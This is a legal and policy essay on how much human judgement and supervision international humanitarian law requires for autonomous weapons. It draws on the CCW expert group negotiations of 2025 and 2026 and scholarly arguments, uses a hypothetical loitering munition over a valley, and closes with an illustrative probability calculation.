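According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the expert group asked in 2025 whether people could in some situations exercise judgement and control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". Human Rights Watch responded by calling for control "at the time of attack, not long before". It agreed that absolute control is unnecessary, but worried that limits become less effective the further in advance they are set. It gave the example of proportionality, which requires the user to determine at the time of a specific attack whether the civilian harm is excessive, in surroundings that may be complex and changing fast.

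The commander's information is fifty minutes old when the munition dives, even if the attack begins at activation, as it does on the ICRC's account. On that account, a judgement made at two o'clock is made at the time of attack, which satisfies the wording of the requirement but not its purpose.

The proportionality rule concerns the harm that an attacker may expect, so applying it always involves a forecast. A pilot who releases a bomb has to predict who will be under it when it lands. The law accepts some delay between judgement and harm, but the delay matters if the facts are likely to change during it. Boulanin and colleagues describe this as the dominant view among states: the more dynamic the surroundings and the more likely the presence of civilians, the closer in time the assessment must be to the use of force. In 2020 the chair of the expert group summarised states as saying that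 judgement must be "reasonably temporally proximate to an attack, to remain valid". A judgement about an empty stretch of sea might hold for hours, while one about a market street might be out of date within a minute.

Human Rights Watch distrusts this reliance on context. It notes that supporters of cluster munitions often said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states that had them repeatedly used them in cities and towns. A state that buys a munition for use in empty valleys may likewise use it over a suburb. This is a fair argument for fixed limits in a treaty, which a commander cannot stretch so easily. It has less bearing on when existing law requires a judgement, because forces that fired cluster munitions into towns were disregarding the context, and a rule about the timing of their decision might not have stopped them.

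Human Rights Watch is right that judgements go out of date, but elapsed time is a poor measure of how outdated they are. The commander's two o'clock judgement may still be sound at four if the valley road is closed and empty, but it may be useless by twenty past two if buses use the road every quarter of an hour.

### Who determines the target, and at what moment

The same problem came up in the expert group's last session, when states argued over which weapons their working description should cover. The draft excluded a system if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack had determined the specific target or group of targets. Brazil feared that this could exclude a weapon whose operators knew the target but nothing about the circumstances in which the weapon would strike it. To meet such concerns, the chair tried adding "and the moment of engagement", so that a system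 would be excluded only if people had determined both.

Israel objected that the essential question is who determines the target, not exactly when the weapon carries out that decision. Once a person has picked the target, it said, a human has already made the critical judgement. China objected that the addition would bring many non-autonomous weapons into the description, because armed forces have had weapons since the First World War that activate passively and whose operators cannot know the moment of engagement in advance. If China meant mines, the ICRC would reply that these are already autonomous weapons. Japan found "moment" too specific, because it may be technically impossible to determine, and also ambiguous, because it is unclear what "engagement" covers.

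Other delegations looked for a looser phrase. The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement" and the United States "timing of attack". Singapore pointed out that nobody can determine the weather or what an adversary will do, and proposed that people should only have to take the anticipated circumstances into account. Brazil thought this would reopen the loophole. Ireland had sided with Brazil the previous afternoon, arguing, according to the UN transcript, that the operator's assessment of a specific target degrades as the system operates over more time and space.

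Israel is right that choosing the target is an important judgement. That choice may settle most of the question of distinction, but it does not settle proportionality, because the target's surroundings can change before the munition arrives. The commander could choose one particular carrier at two o'clock, and a bus could be beside it when the munition reaches it at ten to three.

States also disagreed about what it takes to determine a group. The draft referred to a "specific group of targets", and the ICRC wanted "group of specific targets" instead. Bangladesh explained that the draft wording might let a system pick individual targets within a broader category, whereas the ICRC's would make clear that a person had determined each one. Spain preferred the chair's word order, and South Korea would accept it if delegations shared an understanding of what it meant. As an example of such an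 understanding, Norway said that a convoy of enemy tanks moving down a certain road would be a specific group, but three enemy combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not, even if the operator had identified each of them.

On 4 September the chair kept the phrase and put an interpretation of it on record. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it means a grouping that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A system that itself chooses which objects to engage within a category or class still falls within the description.

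In the valley, a commander who sees four carriers on the road and sends the munition after that column has determined a specific group. A commander who sends it after any carrier of that type has determined only a class, and the munition selects a target from that class. The chair explained who must form the group but did not mention the moment of engagement. The rules on attacks bind both commanders whatever the description covers, and the one who chose the column must still consider who else may be on the road when the munition arrives.

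### How long a judgement may stand

Ireland returned to the timing of the judgement when the group discussed the paragraph on control. It proposed that people must retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". It said that this did not mean constant direct control and that state practice already met the standard. It wanted to prevent a single determination before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely, since that determination becomes less meaningful the longer the weapon operates.

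Germany supported most of the sentence but suggested cutting the final words because they could imply constant oversight, which in its view IHL does not require. Switzerland accepted that people may exercise control through measures taken before or during use, but held that a prior assessment is not enough and that they must also put the necessary measures in place. Czechia stressed that people can exercise judgement at several stages, including legal review, testing and preparation, not only immediately before each engagement. The United States, going further, did not think that existing law requires a specific determination that an attack will be lawful, or that such a determination is always practically possible. In its view, the rules require people to make certain judgements in good faith, based on the information available at the time.

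Ireland's wording is less clear than its explanation. A boundary and a timer that work for two hours arguably give effect to the commander's original judgement throughout the operation, even if nobody can contact the munition. But if the aim is to stop one early determination from standing indefinitely, the commander must also be able to give effect to a new judgement. The experts who will develop an instrument over the next two years, under the mandate Anews reported, could remove the ambiguity by saying whether the commander must be able to give effect to a new judgement or only to the original one.

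The difference matters when the patrol reports the family at half past two and the munition has no receiver. Under Ireland's explanation, the commander should probably not have used that munition for such a long search. Under the American approach, the commander complied if they took the precautions that were feasible and decided in good faith to launch at two o'clock, based on what was known then.

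## The argument that control does not need continuous supervision

A commander who launches a munition that nobody can recall relies on the view that a person may lawfully stop watching a weapon while it is still choosing targets. States and lawyers have defended that view with four claims, which are easier to test as premises:

1. IHL requires people to judge that an attack is lawful, but does not prescribe how they must control the weapon.
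2. A judgement made before activation can cover later strikes if the possible outcomes are few and foreseeable.
3. Armed forces lawfully use some weapons, such as long-range missiles, that nobody supervises after launch.
4. Some engagements are too fast for a supervisor to add anything.

The conclusion is only that IHL does not always require continuous supervision. One lawful use of an unsupervised weapon would prove it, and someone could accept it while still wanting an operator to watch most autonomous weapons most of the time.

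### What the law leaves open

Several states accept the first premise. At the online consultation in May 2025, Varella reports, the United States said that IHL does not require human control as such, and that controlling a weapon is only one way to comply with the law. Australia agreed that neither treaty nor custom makes control a separate requirement. The United Kingdom accepted the American point but added that control is essential for compliance, because people must be able to make informed judgements about the weapon and control its effects. The British position is more useful because it explains why a commander needs control even if no rule requires it.

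One objection is that the law leaves the form of human control open only because nobody foresaw these weapons. Mines Action Canada, a disarmament group, made this point about the drafters of the 1980 Convention, and Austria said that states are responsible for developing the law for new technology. They may well be right that a new treaty is needed, and it could require supervision. But this is a reason to change the law, and anyone who gives it more or less accepts that the present law leaves the form of control open.

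*Autonomous control is human control*, the 2018 post on the ICRC's blog (a personal view, not the organisation's policy), defends the premise more boldly and is harder to accept. It argues that humans make the decisions with autonomous and ordinary weapons alike, because people write the software that runs an autonomous weapon. The choice is then between a decision that a person makes live and a decision process that people defined earlier and put into code. On this view the software is a means of human control, and attackers may in some circumstances meet their legal duties with nobody in or on the loop.

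As with Israel's reliance on a system's design, the difficulty is that the engineers have made no judgement about the valley. A commenter on the post raised a related problem, that programmers can hardly control what a system learns after they have finished with it. The reply was that developers would have to limit what the weapon could learn and verify those limits, but it did not settle whether each new behaviour would need a new legal review.

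This objection defeats the bolder defence but not the first premise. Software can carry out a commander's judgement, much as a timer does, so control may be largely technical. But someone must still have judged the particular attack, and the code cannot make that judgement.

### Judging strikes in advance

Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. Suppose a commander sends a munition to search an uninhabited island for enemy radars for twenty minutes. The commander can more or less list what may happen: the munition hits a radar, finds nothing, or malfunctions and hits bare rock. A judgement that covers all three will probably still be sound when the munition dives to attack. In a farming valley with a road through it, the list is much longer and the commander cannot be sure it is complete.

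According to its critics, the Dutch government has gone further than this premise. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini describe its "wider loop" approach, under which commanders exercise meaningful control when they plan an attack. They grant that this may work for deliberate targeting, in which planners already know that a military objective exists and where it is. They argue that it helps little with dynamic targeting, in which a weapon pursues whatever targets turn up, because planners cannot have assessed a target that nobody had yet found.

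Amoroso and Tamburrini's other criticism is that a state owes civilians a duty of care throughout an attack, but can fulfil it only through people who are able to influence events. If the last human involvement comes at the planning stage, the state can no longer fulfil that duty during the attack. They think this is especially serious for loitering munitions, because the conditions that justified a launch may change quickly while the munition is still searching. They also cite a March 2019 statement in which the ICRC told the expert group that control "in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what IHL requires. This is consistent with the ICRC's view that users must judge when they activate the weapon, since planning may end days earlier and the planners may know much less than the user about the circumstances of the attack.

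Amoroso and Tamburrini still allow some advance judgement. They would treat full autonomy after activation as incompatible with meaningful control, unless its limits in space and time are so strict that every targeting decision is "entirely and reliably traceable to human operators". That exception is close to the second premise. They therefore disagree with the Dutch approach about how much an advance judgement can cover, and on this they seem right. A planning decision about "enemy armour in the north" covers far more situations than any planner could foresee.

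A deeper objection comes from Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who has studied artificial intelligence for more than three decades and wrote the 2016 briefing paper *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*. She argues that military rules always need interpreting because no order fully describes the conditions in which it applies, so soldiers have to judge on the spot whether it fits. Suchman sees this vagueness as useful because it lets a general rule work in situations its author never imagined. A machine, by contrast, needs its designers to specify unambiguously when it should act. Combat rarely allows this, since nobody knows the exact conditions beforehand and the enemy works hard to defeat the other side's assumptions.

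Suchman's main example is the civilian. Engineers have no definition they could turn into a recognition algorithm, because Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. She argues that testing does not solve the problem either, drawing on David Parnas, a computer scientist who wrote about the software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme of the 1980s. Parnas distinguished between software that meets its specification and software that can assess whether the specification fits the conditions it meets. Simulated tests can establish that software meets its specification, but they can never guarantee that it can make that assessment.

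In the valley, the commander turns a legal judgement into an instruction to strike this type of carrier, inside this boundary, before four o'clock. The munition applies those limits without interpreting the law. If the soldiers in a carrier climbed out and held up a white sheet, a human gunner given the same instruction would see that it no longer applied, but the carrier would still match the munition's target profile.

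The reply is that a commander does not need the munition to tell different outcomes apart if all of them would be lawful. Once the commander has established that the island is uninhabited and its radars are unmanned, nothing remains to interpret. Suchman herself excludes from her argument defensive weapons that respond to an unambiguous signal from an unmanned device posing an imminent threat. She concludes that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that identify people, or objects with people in them, as targets.

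The second premise therefore needs a stricter condition than "few and foreseeable". An attack may have only two foreseeable outcomes, such as hitting a carrier full of fighting soldiers or hitting one whose crew has just surrendered, and still need someone to tell them apart. Amoroso and Tamburrini reach a similar conclusion about deserts and the high seas. Even there, they want a person to approve each strike on people or on objects with people inside, because someone must check whether those people are wounded or surrendering. Their rule may be too strict for an attack on a distant warship, where an approving officer might have no more information than the sensors provide. But they are right that an area without civilians can still contain people whom the law protects.

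### Advance control directives

Commanders who judge in advance need a way to do it well. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander authorises a weapon's actions for a period when nobody will be able to intervene. Devitt models it on the advance care directive in medicine, a document in which a patient records which treatments they would want or refuse once they can no longer decide for themselves.

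Preparing the directive matters more than the document itself. The commander would work through possible missions in simulation with lawyers, engineers, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They would slow down fast engagements to examine each step and speed up slow ones to keep people's interest. The directive would then state what the weapon can do, the terrain and weather it suits, the missions and limits the commander authorises, the legal obligations that apply, the risks the commander will accept, and who is responsible for which behaviour. It would also require records for a later review. Devitt argues that a justified weapon ought to have such a directive, not that any particular weapon is justified. Her less controversial examples are robots that look for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and automatic defences against cyber attacks.

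Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Researchers have found much evidence that advance care directives do not affect the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life are complicated and change rapidly with the patient's condition. Planning conversations seldom go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that autonomous systems differ from patients because designers can restrict what the systems do, and the systems will not change their minds about the agreement.

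This addresses only part of the problem. If directives fail because the patient's condition changes in ways nobody planned for, a weapon that follows its instructions exactly makes that failure more likely. Doctors and relatives at the bedside can also interpret a patient's directive when it does not quite fit, but nobody is there to do this for the munition over the valley. A directive might partly make up for this by ordering the weapon to stop when conditions differ from those the commander assumed, and Devitt expects systems to compare sensor data with the directive's baseline. But this helps only with changes the sensors can recognise, and a munition that could reliably recognise a family or a surrender would already avoid most of Suchman's objection.

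Advance control directives are best seen as a way to make a commander's judgement at activation more careful and to leave evidence of how the commander made it. They do not enable a person to foresee a wider range of situations.

### The comparison with missiles

The third premise extends an argument about Article 57 that some states make using the example of fire-and-forget missiles. If a person may fire such a missile and turn to other work, it is not obvious why the law would forbid the same conduct with an autonomous weapon.

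One objection is that the missile's user has picked the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that most fire-and-forget munitions, which steer themselves after launch, lock on to a target that a person has selected. They therefore place these weapons at the highest of their five levels of human control. The munition in the valley steers itself too, but it also selects which carrier to hit.

Amoroso and Tamburrini describe an intermediate case, in which a user fires a salvo of missiles at a group of moving targets and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same vehicle. Each missile in a sense selects its own tank. But if the order was to destroy one specific line of enemy tanks, they think nobody could doubt that the person who gave it chose those targets.

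Amoroso and Tamburrini reach a different conclusion about the British Brimstone missile. In one mode, it searches a "kill box", an area the operator has marked out, and strikes what it finds there. Brimstone cannot loiter, so an operator who fired it without being convinced that the box contained valid targets would waste the missile. Even so, Amoroso and Tamburrini find no link between the human decision and the particular target. They call the case borderline and would not exempt it from their general rule that people should choose the targets.

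An earlier version of the Brimstone missile worked only in autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for the campaign in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement to modify the missiles so that a person could select the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini infer that offensive autonomy is disputed even among the forces that use it. That is fair, but rules of engagement are instructions that a state gives its own forces, and they are often stricter than the law. The episode shows that British commanders did not want the autonomous-only version in that war, but not that using it would have been illegal.

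The comparison with missiles still partly holds despite the objection. A user who picks a military headquarters as the target still does not know who will be walking past when a cruise missile lands, which can be an hour or more after launch. Nobody updates the user's judgement about bystanders during the flight. If this is lawful, a lack of supervision cannot by itself make an attack unlawful.

But the missile's user knows the target's location, is uncertain only about its surroundings, and can study them beforehand. The commander in the valley also doesn't know which carrier the munition will strike, and each carrier has its own surroundings. The third premise is therefore enough to reject a rule that someone must always watch, but it does little to justify a commander leaving both the target and its surroundings unwatched for two hours.

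### When speed leaves no time

Supporters of the fourth premise usually have air defence in mind, where a ship's crew may have only seconds to react. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who want strict human control almost everywhere else, make an exception for exclusively defensive weapons. They name the American Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and the German MANTIS system, which protect people from incoming shells, rockets or missiles.

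Even under their exception, a person supervises the weapon and can override it. They concede that some defensive functions may be too fast for people to follow, and suggest special displays for these, for example with colours that show how closely an incoming object resembles known projectiles. This suggests that the premise overstates the effect of speed. A supervisor who is too slow to stop one shot may still notice that the gun keeps misidentifying something and switch it off before the next engagement.

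Suchman also argues that lawful judgement takes time and that automation steadily reduces the time available. Armed forces justify more automation by the need to react faster, but more automation adds to the complexity and speed that made people too slow in the first place. At the May 2025 consultation, the Interagency Institute, one of the observers, similarly warned that human control is meaningful only while the tempo of operations stays within human cognitive limits. On this view, if a weapon acts too fast for a person to judge, armed forces should slow it down or leave it switched off.

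Whether that is reasonable depends on who sets the pace. The ship's crew did not choose the speed of the incoming missile, and they may die if they refuse to use the gun. The target is also an unmanned object that nobody could mistake for a civilian, which is the kind of case Suchman leaves aside. An attacker such as the commander in the valley, however, decides when to launch, and nothing there requires the munition to strike within two seconds of finding a carrier. If it does so because its designers never provided for a pause, the speed is a choice, and that choice may have ruled out a feasible precaution.

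This answer would weaken if both sides relied on machines. Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer at the University of Copenhagen, expects combat between autonomous weapons to become so fast that people cannot monitor target selection, let alone control it. His paper *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* cites the American term "hyperwar" for this. Attackers might then argue that they have no more choice than the ship's crew. Since the law demands only feasible precautions, that argument would have some merit for a force that would otherwise be destroyed, but not for one that merely prefers to be quick.

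Continuous supervision can also fail when little is happening. Devitt notes that people lose concentration when a system does nothing for long periods, as when an uncrewed vehicle crosses a deep and empty ocean. Her example is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that sails by itself but switches to remote operation when it needs human oversight, for instance to avoid a collision. A person alerted when something changes may well do better than one who has stared at a screen for nine hours. This is a good argument against continuous supervision and, unlike the argument from speed, it gives no reason to remove the person altogether.

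### What states told the chair

In May 2025 the chair of the expert group, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, asked states whether complying with IHL always requires "direct control or oversight" while a weapon selects and engages targets. Varella records that Australia, Brazil, France, Germany and others answered that direct control is not always necessary.

Their reasons differed. Germany said that people will mostly exercise control before the weapon selects and engages a target. Australia said that the law does not necessarily require control during those steps, and that the level of control depends on the context and the type of weapon. Both answers are consistent with the second premise, but in Varella's summary neither state explained how far ahead a judgement may apply.

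France gave a fuller answer, which rejected constant control but kept a role for the operator during deployment. It placed most of the control in the weapon's development and programming and in an "operational framework", which sets rules of engagement and limits the mission in time, space and objectives. But France said that the operator must be able to monitor whether the system remains reliable during deployment, and that some situations call for more direct control, for example to deactivate the weapon when this is necessary and feasible.

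Russia likewise said that people can exercise control by means other than direct control. It listed limits on targets, duration, area and scale, together with testing, timely intervention and deactivation. It added that states should choose the forms and methods for themselves, but this does not follow from the argument. Even if several methods of control may be lawful, the one a state picks may not be enough for a particular attack.

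The ICRC relied on its distinction between controlling a weapon and controlling its effects, and said that people need not have direct physical control of the weapon at all times. Even an operator who watches a screen with a finger on the off switch lacks direct physical control, so this answer alone does not settle whether someone must watch.

Austria came closest to disagreeing. It said that control is always needed, during engagement as well as development. But it accepted that the level of control varies with the context, and it described indirect control as a different quality of control that need not come before the engagement. Austria therefore seems to require some control during the attack, though not necessarily direct control. Human Rights Watch found the question hard to answer without definitions of "direct" and "indirect", and it objected separately to control exercised long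 before an attack.

That complaint was justified, because the chair's question covered both steering a weapon and overseeing it, and a state could think oversight essential but steering unnecessary. The answers are good evidence that few governments believe the law requires a person to steer a weapon throughout its use. They are weaker evidence about continuous supervision, because only Australia's remark about simultaneous control and, to a lesser extent, Germany's clearly addressed it.

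### Doubts about whether human control helps

Heller also doubts that supervision is often useful, a point conceded in the argument so far. He thinks that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as intended, and that no such soldier exists. On compliance with IHL, he writes that "humans are the problem, not the solution".

Heller makes three arguments against real-time control. First, operators tend to trust an automated system too much and approve its mistakes or, once warned about them, to trust it too little and override it when it is right. Second, operators must either stay alert constantly, which exhausts them, or switch suddenly from idleness to a hard decision, when errors are likely. Third, one person cannot follow a swarm of weapons that pick targets together. The experiments behind these claims concern how well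 people judge during an attack, and Heller draws from them the legal conclusion that control does not need continuous supervision.

Heller concludes that people should make their judgements before the fighting starts. Those who program and activate a weapon usually have more time, better information and less reason to be afraid or angry than those who oversee it in combat. He adopts the term "meaningful human certification" from the engineer M. L. Cummings. Once people had selected a lawful target, group of targets or class of target, and then made sure that the weapon could carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers, nobody would need to control it.

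Heller is persuasive about the conditions in which people think well, but he says less about what they know. The commander may be calm at two o'clock and not know that a family will drive into the valley at half past. A tired officer who can see the car is better informed, even if his judgement is worse. Heller also treats programmers and activators together, although only the activator knows anything about the valley. If certification meant approving a class of target and a reliable machine, without assessing the place and time of the attack, it would not meet the standard of situational judgement.

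Applying his critique to a mere power to stop the weapon raises a further problem. The definition he attacks, from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, requires full awareness of the target area, time to deliberate and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. People may well fail to meet this demanding standard. But if an operator over the valley trusts the munition too much and never calls it off, the strike happens just as it would have with no operator. If the operator trusts it too little and calls off a lawful strike, a troop carrier escapes and no civilian dies. The ability to stop an offensive weapon can therefore do little direct harm to civilians, though it can harm them indirectly if commanders launch into busier places because they count on an operator who then fails to act.

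Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, answer critics of human control differently. They accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons might follow IHL as well as people do, or better. They object to these weapons because the law permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not require them to. A soldier can hold fire for any reason or none, whereas an autonomous weapon always uses force to the full extent the law allows.

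Shany and Shereshevsky use a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, which the philosopher Michael Walzer discusses. Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Shooting him would have been lawful, but Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man in that state looked to him like a fellow creature and not like a "Fascist". Shany and Shereshevsky care less about Orwell's compassion than about keeping open the possibility that a person will not act as expected. They therefore define meaningful control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision while the weapon engages its target. They do not consider a decision at launch sufficient, because nobody has yet seen the kind of detail that helped stop Orwell from shooting.

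Heller had already criticised earlier arguments of this kind. He notes that most modern killing takes place at a distance, where the person who fires sees little of the victim, and that a spared soldier may go on to kill others. Walzer tells another story in which British soldiers at Anzio in the Second World War frightened off a German enjoying the spring weather instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends where the trenches were.

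Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is persuasive where an operator can see people, as with a camera over the valley, but not for a gun that shoots down unmanned missiles. It would also count against long-range artillery almost as much as against autonomous weapons. It does not refute Heller's claim about compliance, since they assume for argument's sake that he may be right. They find only some support for their requirement in the general principles of IHL, and more in human rights law. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about choice and still agree that IHL alone does not always require supervision.

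### The choice between readings A and B

Given the objections, the argument refutes reading C as a general rule, but it supports reading A, under which the user judges once at activation, only where the user can already judge every likely strike lawful. The island with its unmanned radars is such a case. The ship's gun during a single engagement is in effect another, because nobody has time for a second judgement. Heller would apply reading A much more widely, but his reasons concern the quality of people's thinking and do not make it easier to foresee what will happen in a busy place.

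For most other attacks the argument leads to reading B. In the valley the carriers have people inside, the road is open, and the commander may have an hour to act on a report. The objections from Suchman and from Amoroso and Tamburrini apply fully here, and none of the four premises is a reason for the commander to give up the ability to respond. But the objections do not require anyone to watch the camera for two hours. A working link and a patrol near the road, with orders to report civilians or a surrender, would meet them about as well as anything feasible could.

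A commander who has only the munition without a receiver would have to change the attack to satisfy reading A. That might mean closing the road first, cutting the search from two hours to ten minutes, and launching only when the patrol can see that the carriers' crews are still fighting.

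## What the standard requires in practice

Closing the road, shortening the search and posting a patrol each make up for something the commander cannot do after launch. The expert group's December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS rolling text, lists such steps in general terms. Besides the limits and safeguards already mentioned, it calls for a defined perimeter and a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. It also covers whether users understand what the weapon can and cannot do.

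The group reworked this list before adopting its final report in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting the report a week later that it specifies "relevant measures" for exercising control and judgement. He added that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. Austria complained that important paragraphs had gone. The campaign Stop Killer Robots also thought the text had become much weaker in the last hours, The Straits Times reported in *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The December draft therefore shows the kinds of measure states had in mind, but it can't be relied on for the exact words they adopted.

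States also disagreed about whether users need every measure on the list. The ICRC told the group that they do, although the details will vary, while Canada denied that the measures are cumulative and Israel called them practical tools for particular circumstances. Whatever their legal force, the measures address different ways in which a commander can appear to exercise judgement without really doing so.

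### Understanding the weapon

A commander cannot judge what a munition will hit without knowing what triggers it. Suppose the manual labels the target profile "troop carriers", but the software responds to any object six to eight metres long, with a hot engine at the front, that moves faster than ten kilometres an hour. A commander who knows only the label has no reason to ask whether a combine harvester would also match the profile.

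The December draft would have states test the weapon, including through realistic simulations of its use, and train both its operators and those in the chain of command. It takes many tests to establish that the munition rarely makes mistakes. To be 95% confident that it misidentifies fewer than one civilian vehicle in fifty, testers would have to show it about 150 such vehicles without an error. The result would hold only for vehicles and conditions like those in the test. A munition tested in summer on dry roads may do worse in snow, or at harvest time, when machines the testers didn't consider are on the road. The ICRC therefore wanted tests in "realistic and variable" surroundings.

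Commanders can also misunderstand a weapon because important information never reaches them. The engineers may know that the munition confuses harvesters with troop carriers, while the commander has only a two-page summary that leaves this out. Later changes to the software can make even a good summary wrong, which is why the December draft asks states to review any modification that significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets.

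On 3 September 2026 the chair changed the draft on this point. According to the UN transcript, he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, and that the text would instead ensure that the weapon "can be understood". States can promise this more easily, but a weapon with a clear manual can be understood even if the commander hasn't read the manual. Situational judgement requires the commander to have read and understood it.

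Practice with invented cases may help. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes a field manual from the UN's disarmament research institute that sets out realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, with questions to guide the legal analysis. A commander who has worked through such cases will probably think of the harvester sooner, though no manual will cover the exact situation in the valley.

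### Knowing the area

The December draft requires those responsible to be able to anticipate the weapon's effects. They cannot do this without current knowledge of the area, though the draft does not list such knowledge as a separate item. The commander needs to know how many vehicles resembling troop carriers use the road, at what times, and who lives or works beside it.

Daily averages can mislead a commander about the traffic at a particular time. An average of three similar vehicles an hour may mean none at night and fifteen between four and five in the afternoon, so a commander who relies on it to launch at four would underestimate the traffic by a factor of five. Information also has gaps that are hard to notice. For example, drone footage of an empty road may not show the people under the trees next to it.

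The attack itself may change the area. After the first strike, families may flee along the road, and enemy soldiers may leave their carriers and take civilian lorries. The information the commander had at launch, however good, describes the valley before that strike. This is a strong reason to limit the number of strikes.

According to the UN transcript, Singapore told the expert group that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not demand perfect prediction. Canada suggested referring to effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. Both points are sound, but neither excuses a commander who could have asked a patrol about afternoon traffic and didn't.

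### Limits on targets, area, time and strikes

Limits reduce what the commander has to foresee. They do so in different ways, and each can fail while the others work.

A limit on target types rules out some objects altogether. If the target profile covers only tracked vehicles, the commander no longer has to consider buses, but must still consider tracked farm machinery and people near a genuine military vehicle. The limit fails when an object keeps its shape but loses its military role, or when its crew surrenders.

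A geographical limit keeps the munition away from places the commander has not assessed. It depends on the munition determining its own position, which jamming of satellite navigation can prevent. The limit also does not keep people from entering the area, so the commander has to assess the roads that lead into the area as well as the area itself.

A limit on how long a weapon can operate shortens the period its user has to predict. Traffic on a road is easier to predict for the next ten minutes than for the next two hours. But the limit works only if the munition is harmless once the time is up. If it lands in a field with a live warhead, it is still a danger to anyone farming there after the attack has ended.

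Limiting the number of strikes does little to prevent the first mistake, but it keeps the weapon from repeating it. If the munition carries several small warheads and mistakes harvesters for troop carriers, a limit of one strike confines the damage to a single harvester. The text the chair proposed in September no longer mentioned the number of engagements, and the ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked him to restore it. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered the point, but wanted guidance as concrete as possible. It said that setting a limit after which someone must authorise the weapon again was a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent.

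All these limits can be nominal. As the ICRC pointed out, the list sets no maximum area or time, so a weapon that searched 500 square kilometres for three days would still count as limited in both. The ICRC also noted that the wording required only that a user "can" set limits and deactivate the weapon, not that they do so. A munition with an adjustable timer would then comply even if every commander left the timer at its maximum. For situational judgement, a limit counts only if it excludes outcomes that the commander could not judge lawful in advance. The two-hour limit in the valley does this only if the school bus comes after the two hours have passed.

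### Keeping the mission the same

Under the December draft, the system must not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. The commander's judgement at two o'clock concerned one type of carrier in one area. If the munition finds nothing and extends its search to the next village, or learns that lorries often travel with the carriers and adds them to its targets, nobody has judged the resulting attack.

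The word "significantly" is the weak point, because ten small extensions of the search area may add up to a large one even if none is significant by itself. In September the chair chose "material" for such changes because he thought "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous, but "material" is about as open to dispute.

Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL. It argued that a lawful update may happen without human involvement at that moment, within limits people have set beforehand. This is reasonable for a munition that chooses a new flight path inside the same area. It is less satisfactory as a general test, because someone would have to determine whether the changed mission is lawful, and the person who judged the original mission may not know that it has changed.

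Türkiye recorded a similar understanding just before the group adopted its report. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that the rule does not exclude autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. Navigation is usually harmless, but self-protection may not be, because a weapon that fires back at whatever fires on it effectively has a second target profile. The commander would have to judge that profile too, including the possibility that a frightened farmer firing a shotgun would match it.

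### Stopping the weapon

The December draft accepts two ways of stopping a weapon, timely deactivation and self-neutralisation. A recall order lets users respond to new information, such as a bus on the road, but it requires a working link and someone to report what is happening. A self-neutralising mechanism needs no link, but it works only under conditions that its designers or users chose in advance. If the only condition is a two-hour time limit, the mechanism will not protect a bus that appears in the first hour.

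Whether a recall comes in time depends on every step from observation to order. Suppose the patrol takes four minutes to get its report through, the commander needs one minute to decide, and the munition dives ten seconds after finding a target. The recall works if the bus comes into view more than five minutes before the munition reaches that stretch of road. If the patrol can speak directly to the munition's operator, half a minute may be enough. Armed forces can therefore make the same weapon much easier to control by changing their lines of communication.

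Self-neutralising mechanisms sometimes fail. If one in a hundred fails, a force that uses a thousand munitions leaves about ten armed on the ground. Destroying munitions in the air avoids this, but the falling debris is more dangerous over a market than over a field.

A commander can't add a receiver to a munition on the morning of an attack. UNODA makes this point in announcing a briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on how armed forces buy artificial intelligence. The announcement describes procurement as the phase when states carry out legal reviews and specify what the human and the machine must be able to do together. If the officials who ordered the munition left out the radio link to save money, everyone who later uses it may be unable to meet reading B.

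### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much the limits matter compared with supervision. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that *r* civilian vehicles similar to a troop carrier pass through the search area each hour, that the munition is active for *T* hours, and that it mistakes each such vehicle for a carrier with probability *p*. On average *rT* similar vehicles pass, and the munition would mistake *rTp* of them. If the vehicles arrive at random and the errors are independent of one another, the probability of no error at all is exp(−*rTp*). The probability of at least one wrongful strike is therefore:

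1 − exp(−*rTp*)

"Wrongful" means here only that the munition hits a civilian vehicle. Whether the commander has broken the law is a separate matter.

If three similar vehicles pass through the valley each hour, the search lasts two hours, and the munition mistakes one vehicle in fifty for its target (*p* = 0.02), the chance of a wrongful strike is about 11%. In a town where twenty similar vehicles pass each hour and the search lasts six hours, the chance with the same munition is about 91%. The last column of the table assumes that a supervisor stops half of the errors. That figure is arbitrary, because how reliably people catch such errors is a separate question.

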